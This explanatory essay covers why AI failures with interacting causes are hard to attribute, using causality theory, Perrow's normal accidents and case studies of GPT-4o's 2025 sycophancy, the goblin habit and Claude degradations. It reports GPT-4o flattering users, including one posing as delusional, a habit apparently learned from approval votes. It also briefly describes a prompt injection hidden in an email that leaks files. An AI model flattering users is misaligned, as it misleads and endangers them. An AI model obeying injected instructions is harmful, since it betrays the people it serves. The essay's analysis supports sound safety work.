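# Why the causes of unexpected AI failures are hard to understand, predict and attribute

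## What it means for a failure to have interacting causes

AI systems in public use sometimes fail in ways that nobody at the company responsible expected. Investigators usually want to name the cause of such a failure, but they often find several conditions that did harm only in combination. Before AI, engineers, sociologists and philosophers encountered this problem in nuclear plants, spacecraft and puzzles about forest fires, and they supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing it.

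Unexpected failures have three sources. The first is a combination of facts that are each harmless, or at least unnoticed, alone. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) recounts how the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its landing legs gave off a normal burst of electronic noise as they unfolded, and its software treated the noise as touchdown and shut off the engines. The second is a situation nobody planned for. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents, describes a US Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud missile in the last days of the Gulf War after running for longer than its specialists thought any crew would leave it on. The third is a person who sets out to cause the failure, for instance through prompt injection, which can mean hiding an instruction in a web page so that an AI model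 reading the page will obey it.

One failure can have all three. Suppose an attacker hides such an instruction in an email. The company's AI assistant happens to have permission to read private files and send messages, and its designers had considered only messages from employees. If the files leak, the attacker, the combination of permissions and the designers' oversight all contributed.

A *contributing factor* is a condition that helped cause a failure, whether or not it would have been enough alone. A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the failure would not have happened. Two factors *interact* when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. A *latent fault* is a defect that does no visible harm until another condition exposes it, like the timing error in the Patriot's software. Many investigations end by naming a *root cause*, a single underlying cause,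 but people often dispute whether there was one.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) ties investigators' habit of singling out one factor to what people consider normal. A forest fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a match, but oxygen is nearly always there, so people treat it as a background condition and call the match the cause. This helps explain how two honest investigators can name different root causes if they disagree about what was ordinary. Halpern worries that anyone modeling an accident can make a causal claim come out false by choosing a convenient ranking of what is normal.

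### Two factors and one fire

Lightning strikes a forest, an arsonist drops a lit match in it, and the forest burns down. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes two versions of this story. In the first, called the wet forest here, the fire needs both the lightning and the match. In the second, the dry forest, either alone would have been enough.

The but-for test works well in the wet forest, where the fire needs both the lightning and the match. Removing either one prevents the fire, so each is a but-for cause. In the dry forest, either one is enough to burn everything down, so removing only one doesn't prevent the fire. Neither is then a but-for cause, and the test fails to identify any cause of the fire.

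In an *ablation*, engineers remove one factor at a time and rerun the system to see whether the failure goes away. This can mislead them when causes interact, as when lightning and a lit match both reach a forest. If the forest is dry, either one is enough to start a fire, so removing just one never prevents it and neither looks like a cause. If the forest is wet, the fire needs both. An engineer who removes the lightning first will see no fire, and if she stops there, she will report the lightning as the root cause and miss the match.

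Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a fix in 2001. Their definition starts from a model, which is a list of variables with equations for how they affect one another. If L is 1 when lightning strikes and M is 1 when someone drops a match, the fire is min(L, M) in the wet forest and max(L, M) in the dry one. An actual cause must meet three conditions. First, both the cause and the effect must have happened. Second, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because the sneeze adds nothing. Third, the cause must pass a looser but-for test, in which the investigator may imagine some other variables set differently before asking whether changing the candidate cause changes the effect. In the dry forest, she imagines that nobody dropped a match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and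 by the same reasoning so is the match.

That freedom to imagine other changes needs limits. In a stock example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If we imagine that Billy didn't throw, the bottle's breaking depends on Suzy's throw, which correctly makes her throw a cause. But if we imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the same reasoning makes Billy's throw a cause, although his rock never touched the bottle. Halpern and Pearl's answer is to add variables for whose rock hit and to restrict which imagined changes count. Halpern's 2015 version has the simplest restriction: the investigator may hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Removing Billy's throw never saves the bottle,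 whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

Investigators cannot tell which of two faults caused a software failure from a record showing only that both were present. They also need a record of the steps between the faults and the failure.

The stricter version no longer lets us imagine the match away, so in the dry forest neither factor is a cause by itself. The cause is the two together, and each is part of it. Halpern counts this in favour of the new definition, because it distinguishes the two forests and the older versions do not. He also says he knows of no convincing way to prove any such definition right.

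Causes are harder to identify when contributions differ in size. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, neither is, and under the 2015 definition only the two together are the cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under that definition, but under the older ones B's status depends on whether A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms. It seems odd for B's status to depend on that, and Halpern is unsure what the right answer is in this case.

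In all these versions, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives each cause a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each of her voters has degree 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one vote, so each has degree 1/6. The lightning and the match each have degree 1 in the wet forest, where N is 0, and degree 1/2 in the dry forest, where N is 1.

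A different way to produce numbers comes from game theory. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, describe how researchers have borrowed the *Shapley value*, a rule for dividing a cost or a surplus fairly among the people who jointly produced it. The idea is to add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, note how much the outcome changes when each arrives, and average. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining what groups of AI agents do together, uses the standard formula:

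$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\left[\,Y(S \cup \{i\}) - Y(S)\,\right]$$

Here A is the set of all N factors, S is any group of factors without i, and Y(S) is the outcome when only the factors in S are present. With two factors, both weights are 1/2. In the wet forest, the lightning adds 0 if it arrives before the match and 1 if it arrives after. In the dry forest, it adds 1 if it arrives before and 0 if it arrives after, so its average contribution is 1/2 in both forests.

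| | Fire needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, older versions | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 version | Both are causes | The pair is the cause, each is part of it |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

So the five methods disagree about a fire with two known factors, which is acceptable because they answer different questions. Shapley shares always add up to the whole effect, so they are useful for dividing a bill. But they are the same in both forests, so they don't show what someone trying to prevent the next fire most needs to know, which is that removing either factor is enough in the wet forest, while both must be removed in the dry one. Degree of responsibility does show this difference, and Chockler and Halpern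 suggest using it to measure fault tolerance. When any one of three redundant components would keep a system working, each has degree 1/3, and the system can lose two of them.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) repeats the criticism that their number ignores how many causes an agent takes part in. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which three players all get 1/2, although one belongs to both responsible pairs and the others to only one each. A failure would have this structure if it happened whenever component C was faulty, or whenever A and B both were. With all three faulty, the Shapley value is 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B, which seems closer to what an engineer would want.

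Degrees of responsibility can also fail to reflect how much each cause contributed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and another leaves 100. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and say that intuitively the person who left 900 pounds should get more. The 1/2 looks like a mistake, because the porch would have held if either person had left nothing, and in that case their own rule gives each person 1. The weighted formula they offer as a remedy also seems to give each person 1.

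Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the outcome for every possible group of factors, and N factors form 2^N groups, about a million for 20 factors. *MACIE* samples groups at random instead. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Shapley values to groups of agents whose actions have uncertain results.

The larger problem is that every row of the table assumes we already know the equations, which here means knowing whether the forest was wet or dry. Chockler and Halpern partly address this with *degree of blame*, the average degree of responsibility over all the situations a person considers possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. In Halpern's example, a person considers three possibilities equally likely: there was lightning but no match; there were both, and either would have started the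 fire; or there were both, and the fire needed both. The match's degree of blame is then (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 1/2. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but only among possibilities that someone has thought of.

### Perrow and the normal accident

The best-known theory of unforeseen accidents came from the sociologist Charles Perrow's study of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where in 1979 a series of technical malfunctions and human errors badly damaged a reactor and nearly caused a disastrous release of radiation. Perrow found it hard to name a single cause. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, summarise his conclusion that most such accidents have several trivial causes, each harmless alone and each common enough that they will eventually coincide. Perrow called these *normal accidents* because they result from the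 way the system is built, however rarely they happen.

Perrow sorted systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a linear system, events follow one another in an expected order. In a complex one, parts affect each other in ways nobody designed, and the signals that reach the operators can be indirect or ambiguous. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for hospital staff, a system is complex in Perrow's sense when no single operator can immediately foresee what a given action will do. A *tightly coupled* system has so little slack that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, since someone can usually stand in for a professor who cannot teach. Railways are tightly coupled but fairly linear. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow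 expected accidents there whatever the precautions.

According to Leveson and colleagues, the crisis at Three Mile Island began with a small local problem and grew quickly, while the operators misunderstood how their actions related to the defects they were seeing. Either the speed or the misunderstanding alone might have been survivable. Operators who are confused by a plant can test their guesses if they have plenty of time, and operators with no time can still do well if the plant behaves as they expect. Operators facing both problems must act on their first guess, and if it is wrong, their action becomes another cause of the failure.

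Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central command, because small mishaps spread fast, while complexity calls for decisions by the people on the spot who understand the equipment, and an organisation cannot easily have both. *Machine Failing* gives a military example of how odd the triggering combinations can be. In 1979, US warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack because someone had loaded data from a training tape at the same moment as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed. The United States began to prepare its retaliation.

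Perrow argues that adding safeguards against such failures can backfire. A backup is another component, with its own connections to the rest of the system. The Challenger space shuttle had two rubber seals, called O-rings, where one should have been enough. Leveson and colleagues point out that the primary ring's failure caused the secondary ring to fail, so the two were not as independent as they appeared. The second ring also made managers more confident about launching in the cold.

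### Where AI sits on Perrow's chart

Bianchi and colleagues classify current AI as a complex system, on the grounds that nobody can directly interpret what a large neural network will do with an input it has not seen. Their example is machine translation. Older systems worked in stages, and engineers checked the output of each stage before it reached the next. A modern system is a single network without those checkpoints.

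The article is less consistent about coupling. Early on, it calls AI systems "highly complex and increasingly coupled" and says they already meet Perrow's criteria. Later, it says AI models are not yet tightly coupled, because few products feed one model's output into another. It expects this to change, and points to systems that use one model's output as the *reward signal* (the score that makes some responses more likely in training and others less) for another. The article was written in 2022, before AI agents that act through chains of tools came into wide use, so the later description is now more out of date than the earlier one.

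Bianchi and colleagues also add two properties that Perrow did not need for nuclear plants. *Availability* means that almost anyone can obtain and run an AI model, whereas few people can build a reactor. This spreads the possible points of failure around the world and makes misuse easier. *Incompleteness* means that AI systems work only up to some level of accuracy and often do worse on data unlike what they were trained on. Bianchi and colleagues count attacks that trick a model as a sign of incompleteness, so malicious use falls under both properties. If a language model ever controls a car, one easy remedy they propose is a screen asking the driver to confirm each operation, which would loosen the coupling.

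The claim that it is "only a matter of time" before AI has a normal accident rests on analogy and a handful of incidents. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, makes a more modest claim, which does not require accidents to be inevitable. He classes AI systems, and the societies that use them, as complex systems, where an intervention often has *side effects* (unintended results that are harmful or unwanted) that examining the parts in isolation will not reveal.

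### Are such accidents really inevitable?

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors agree with Perrow about complexity and coupling but think he drew the wrong conclusion. If his chart predicted accidents, the industries in its dangerous corner should have more of them. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft there, but no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and commercial aviation has a remarkably low accident rate. He put manufacturing at the safe end, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have high accident rates. Perrow conceded that he might have judged an industry's coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

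A defender of Perrow could answer that a system with a clean record may just have been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected a long list of near-misses with nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues remark that a reader can take this list as proof of how close the world came to disaster or of how well the defences held. The record alone is not enough to tell which reading is right.

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run hazardous technology but rarely have accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited the good records to habits like staying preoccupied with failure, deferring to expertise and giving front-line staff authority. This *high-reliability* research implies that the right culture can make accidents rarer than Perrow expected.

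The reply from Leveson and colleagues is fairly damaging. The organisations in those studies were mostly not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may abort a landing, but he has authority only to take the safer action. The organisations also used stable technology and, by La Porte's own description, understood almost fully how it worked. Listing the habits of organisations with good records does not prove that the habits produced the records. AI developers change their products constantly and cannot yet explain much of what happens inside them, so the high-reliability findings apply poorly to them, though borrowing the habits might still do some good.

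Leveson argues that both camps wrongly assume that accidents begin with something breaking. The Mars Polar Lander's legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the spacecraft crashed because its designers had not accounted for an interaction between them. Leveson sees safety as a property of the whole system, consisting of constraints on how the system may pursue its goal. A chemical plant, for example, can produce chemicals very reliably while poisoning its neighbours. In her view, an accident means that the design or the organisation failed to enforce one of these constraints.

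Accidents are less inevitable than Perrow suggests, because engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a design. They can remove a hazard, separate parts that don't need to interact, or add an interlock that blocks a dangerous action. But Leveson and colleagues admit that linear, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which is why engineers don't build everything that way. Perrow's pessimism is still partly justified, because a company that could build the safer design may decide not to.

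*Machine Failing* makes a different objection, using the case of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators traced the failure to a software timing error that made missile tracking less precise the longer the system ran continuously. Technical specialists knew about the error and had developed a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they thought crews were unlikely to run the computer for so long without a reboot. The article argues that the accident was not normal, even though the system was complex and tightly coupled, because people understood the cause and a fix was available. It attributes the accident to the distance between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it, and cites one study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that matter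 for safety were made at the concept stage, long before any crew used the system.

Bringing users in earlier would probably have helped at Dhahran, but according to the article, even closely involved operators cannot anticipate every scenario in which a system will run.

### Nobody knew, the wrong people knew, or nobody could have known

The Dhahran failure is useful for separating three claims that people conflate when they call a failure mysterious: that nobody understood the causes at the time, that somebody understood them but nobody in a position to act did, and that nobody could have understood them however hard they looked. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

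The knowledge needed to foresee the failure at Dhahran existed, but it was divided between the specialists and the crews. The specialists understood the timing error but were wrong about how crews used the battery, which they could have learned by talking to them.

Leveson and colleagues, following the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, describe the ferry accident at Zeebrugge as a case where separate groups made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the traffic schedule and the running of the vessel. Each decision could be correct in its own setting, but none of the people making them knew how theirs might interact with the rest. Nobody understood the combination, but that does not establish that nobody could have. The same is true of the Mars Polar Lander, where the noise from the legs was normal and expected, so people could have taken it into account.

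Perrow makes the strong claim that in some systems nobody could have understood how the causes of a failure interacted. The claim is more plausible if it is limited to understanding the failure while it is happening. Investigators could reconstruct the Three Mile Island accident afterwards, but the operators could not work it out at the time. As a claim about prediction, it depends on the number of possible interactions, which in a large system far exceeds what any set of tests can cover. The false missile alert of 1979 is about as good an example of this as any case here. Neural networks are also hard to predict because nobody can yet tell from inspecting a model what it will do with a new input, though better tools could change that.

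How much someone is to blame for a failure depends on whether we judge them by what they believed or by what they should have known. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed, but it is high given what he should have known, if the danger was well documented and a blood pressure test would have revealed the risk. A company that says its product failed in an unforeseeable way is asking to be judged by what it believed, while its critics will usually want to judge it by what it should have known.

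The critics should allow for the advantage of hindsight. An investigator who finds the fatal combination of causes in a week knew from the start that one existed. Leveson and colleagues note that operators who break the rules in an emergency sometimes prevent an accident and sometimes cause one, and that the information needed to tell which is usually available only afterward.

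## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and the chatbot began praising almost anything. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a user who pitched a joke business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, the model praised that person's clarity and self-trust. Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model agrees with or flatters users who need a correction.

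OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a *postmortem* (a written account of a failure and its causes) dated 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

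### How OpenAI assembled the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For a typical update, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them in one model, and then evaluate that model for launch.

Engineers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might score correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. The resulting behaviour depends on which signals the engineers include and how much weight they give each.

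The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data, "among others". OpenAI did not list the others or publish any weights. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes and narrowed them to a handful. They released the one known internally as HH.

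### The proposed mechanism

The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog commentary with the same title as the postmortem, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the votes this way before, since it had collected them for a couple of years. The votes are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

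OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This could happen even if the primary signal itself had not changed. The model is trained on the total score, so a new signal that rewards flattery offsets part of the primary signal's penalty for it.

Memory is the least certain part of the explanation. OpenAI had seen cases where memory made the flattery worse but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The postmortem does not explain how the fresher data could have contributed to the flattery.

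An invented example shows how several changes, each tolerable alone, could together cause a bad result. Suppose flattering answers receive 0.7 less reward on average than frank ones, so training discourages flattery. Three changes then each raise the average reward for flattering answers by 0.3 relative to frank ones. After one change, flattering answers still receive 0.4 less, and after two, 0.1 less. After all three, they receive 0.2 more, so training encourages flattery.

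The effects on the score simply add up. But because the model starts to flatter people only when the score passes zero, engineers who test one change at a time and check only for flattery can miss the problem. They could have predicted it by measuring the score itself, since a rise from -0.7 to -0.4 is a warning, and three such rises would take the score above zero.

How sharply the behaviour changes depends on how hard training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for what this kind of training produces in the ideal case:

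$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π₀(y | x) is the model's original probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the push. If all flattering answers earn one reward and all frank answers earn another, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(β × net score). Take β = 10 and a model that originally flatters half the time, both again invented:

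| Changes included | Net score | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | -0.7 | 0.1% |
| One | -0.4 | 1.8% |
| Two | -0.1 | 27% |
| All three | +0.2 | 88% |

Each change alone adds less than two percentage points, but the three together add about 88. So factors whose effects on the reward simply add up can still interact in their effects on the behaviour users see.

Real rewards vary from answer to answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that training then increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If training pushes gently towards higher rewards (small β), this amounts to comparing average rewards, as in the example. If it pushes strongly (large β), a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even when correcting answers have the higher average reward,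 so an engineer who checked only the averages could predict the wrong direction of change.

### Why the checks missed it

Thresholds might explain why the separate tests looked fine, but OpenAI also tested the combined model before launch. The company's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked flattery. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas the users in this case were doing nothing wrong.

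Including a flattery test would have taken little foresight. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A small trial can miss problems, and this one was also poorly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and the update had used the same kind of vote as a reward. A model trained to win users' approval should do well on such a test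 even if it wins that approval through flattery.

Expert testers, who talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", came closest to catching the problem. Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be accurate if the warning never entered the formal test results, but according to the reporters, the testers had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

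Management released the update because the numbers were favourable, despite unfavourable impressions of the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. By the distinction drawn in the discussion of Dhahran, this failure could have been known about in advance, because some people inside the company noticed the behaviour in time to stop it without needing to know its cause.

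### One culprit or several

The cause is harder to settle, partly because OpenAI's explanation changed within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, also told users the team had given too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up votes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, write that teams examined HH and found one cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked.

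The postmortem of 2 May is broader and more cautious. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have" contributed in combination with the others. Willison compared it to a good report on a service outage, and took it to mean that memory might be involved but was not definitively the cause.

Both explanations could be partly right if the votes caused most of the flattery and the other changes caused the rest. But they make different predictions. If the votes were enough on their own, a model trained with only that change would flatter people, and removing the memory change would not have prevented the failure. If the invented example is closer to the truth, the votes alone would have been harmless, and removing any one of the three changes would have prevented the failure. An ablation could distinguish between these two cases, but OpenAI's post reports none.

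The main evidence that the changes caused the flattery in combination is that each "had looked beneficial individually". This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there was no launch test for flattery, so a change that caused flattery by itself could also have looked beneficial.

Removing changes one at a time might not identify the cause either, since the update contained more than the three changes OpenAI named. In the example, a fourth change worth 0.3 would raise the net score to +0.5. Removing any one change would then leave +0.2, and the model would still flatter people. As in the dry forest, no single change would be a but-for cause. Engineers would have to try removing changes in groups, and four changes make 16 possible combinations.

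The rollback was a crude ablation because it removed all of the update's changes at once. At best it could show that something in the update mattered, and even that result is unclear because the version OpenAI restored, a late-March one known internally as GG, may also have been too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other company leaders had already received a wave of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update seems to have worsened an existing tendency, so an explanation that covers only that update's changes is incomplete.

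The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days before GG replaced it as the default, which also limits how many of these cases can be attributed to HH.

### What researchers have tested since

OpenAI does not appear to have published an ablation of the April update, but it did build the sycophancy test it had lacked. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. On the offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. These results fit the idea that reward signals control flattery, but they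 are weak evidence about which of the April changes caused the trouble, because GPT-5 was a different model and OpenAI had trained it directly against flattery.

Shapira and colleagues tested the general mechanism outside OpenAI. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and fell on the others. This is good evidence that whether agreement rises or falls depends on which kind of reply the reward model scores higher. However, the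 experiment did not use OpenAI's reward signals. Shapira and colleagues also describe earlier evidence on how training with such rewards affects sycophancy, including OpenAI's account, as mostly observational and unable to separate causes cleanly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), comes closer to testing the ingredients separately. It first measured whether people prefer agreeable answers. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two replies, the winning reply was more agreeable than the loser 28.4 percent of the time and less agreeable 19.8 percent of the time. The rest were ties. That is a weak preference, and in many cases the user was right and deserved agreement. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap on Chatbot Arena grew from 8.6 to 23.4 points. In a dataset built from annotators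 in five countries, it was slightly negative. ChatGPT's thumbs votes probably resemble Chatbot Arena more, since ordinary users cast them. OpenAI's worry about them is therefore plausible, even though people do not prefer flattery in every setting.

The same researchers also trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, with another AI model as the judge. They chose 20 pleasant-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to favour agreement. For each value, Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, generated a scoring guide, which the researchers used in two versions, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. The guide for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position, although nobody had asked for a guide about flattery. After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for showing these values gave inappropriate agreement 39.9 percent of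 the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models rewarded for the opposites. This gap of 3 points had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The effect is small, and training on randomly picked values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others, but the controlled experiment shows that a well-meant reward signal can increase flattery as a side effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found stronger results on memory. They placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and compared the answers of 14 models with and without it. The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, with an average of 7. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question. OpenAI had no evidence in May 2025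 that memory broadly increases flattery, but these results suggest that it can, at least with invented users and questions designed to invite agreement.

There is now decent support for the claims that votes could reward flattery and that memory could worsen it. But no one has publicly tested the claim specific to OpenAI's postmortem, that several changes were harmful only in combination. None of these experiments combined the changes, and outsiders cannot rerun the April training without OpenAI's data and reward signals.

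### The goblins

A year later, OpenAI got further with a less serious problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. It rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time investigators found a pattern. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

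The investigators compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. They also tracked the words through training and found that mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the habit had spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

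The attribution for the goblins is much better than the one for HH, but the investigators had several advantages. They could count how often a word appeared, while judging flattery requires deciding whether the user deserved the praise. The goblins were concentrated in one small part of the product. They were also fairly harmless, so the company could spend months investigating them, whereas the HH postmortem came out a week after the rollout.

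OpenAI calls the Nerdy reward the root cause, but does not report retraining a model without that signal and changing nothing else. It also says that answers containing the creature words could end up in the example data for later training, which would make the words more common still. GPT-5.5 started training before the investigators reached this explanation. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, and its example data contained many mentions of goblins.

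## The two periods of degraded Claude output, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and again in 2026, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. Both times, the company traced the complaints to the software around the models. These failures were easier to trace than GPT-4o's flattery because engineers can undo a change to that software and run the system again, but finding the causes still took weeks.

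Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which degraded some of its answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. The models involved came in three sizes, named Haiku, Sonnet and Opus from smallest to largest.

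### Three faults in one month

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary short requests, for reasons Anthropic's postmortem does not explain. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they balanced load between servers, which accidentally sent more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

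The routing fault might have remained a minor problem without the load-balancing change, which would presumably have done no harm if the routing had been correct. Both were necessary causes of that bad weekend, although only the routing fault was a mistake in the usual sense.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, the follow-up messages would probably go there too, which concentrated the harm on fewer users. Suppose 100 users send 100 messages each, and 80 of the 10,000 messages go wrong. If the errors are random, about 55 users get at least one, and most of them will ignore it. With sticky routing, one user could get all 80 while the other 99 notice nothing. About 30 percent of the people actually using Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. For customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud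 service, fewer than 0.0004 percent of requests did.

The second fault was easier to recognise. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. These servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might include a Thai greeting, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

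### The compiler fault

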